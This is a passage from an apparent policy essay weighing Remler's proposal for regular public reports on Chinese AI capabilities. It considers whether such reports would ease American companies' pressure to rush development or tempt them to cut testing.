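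The models are relevant to Remler's proposal for regular public reports. Chinese developers already know how good their systems are, so an American report would mainly change what Americans believe. If it corrected an exaggerated fear, as an accurate report would have done after the headlines that China had erased America's lead, companies would have less reason to rush. If it showed that a rival was closer than they thought, it might tempt them to cut their testing. But they would probably find that out anyway from the scores Chinese developers are eager to publish.
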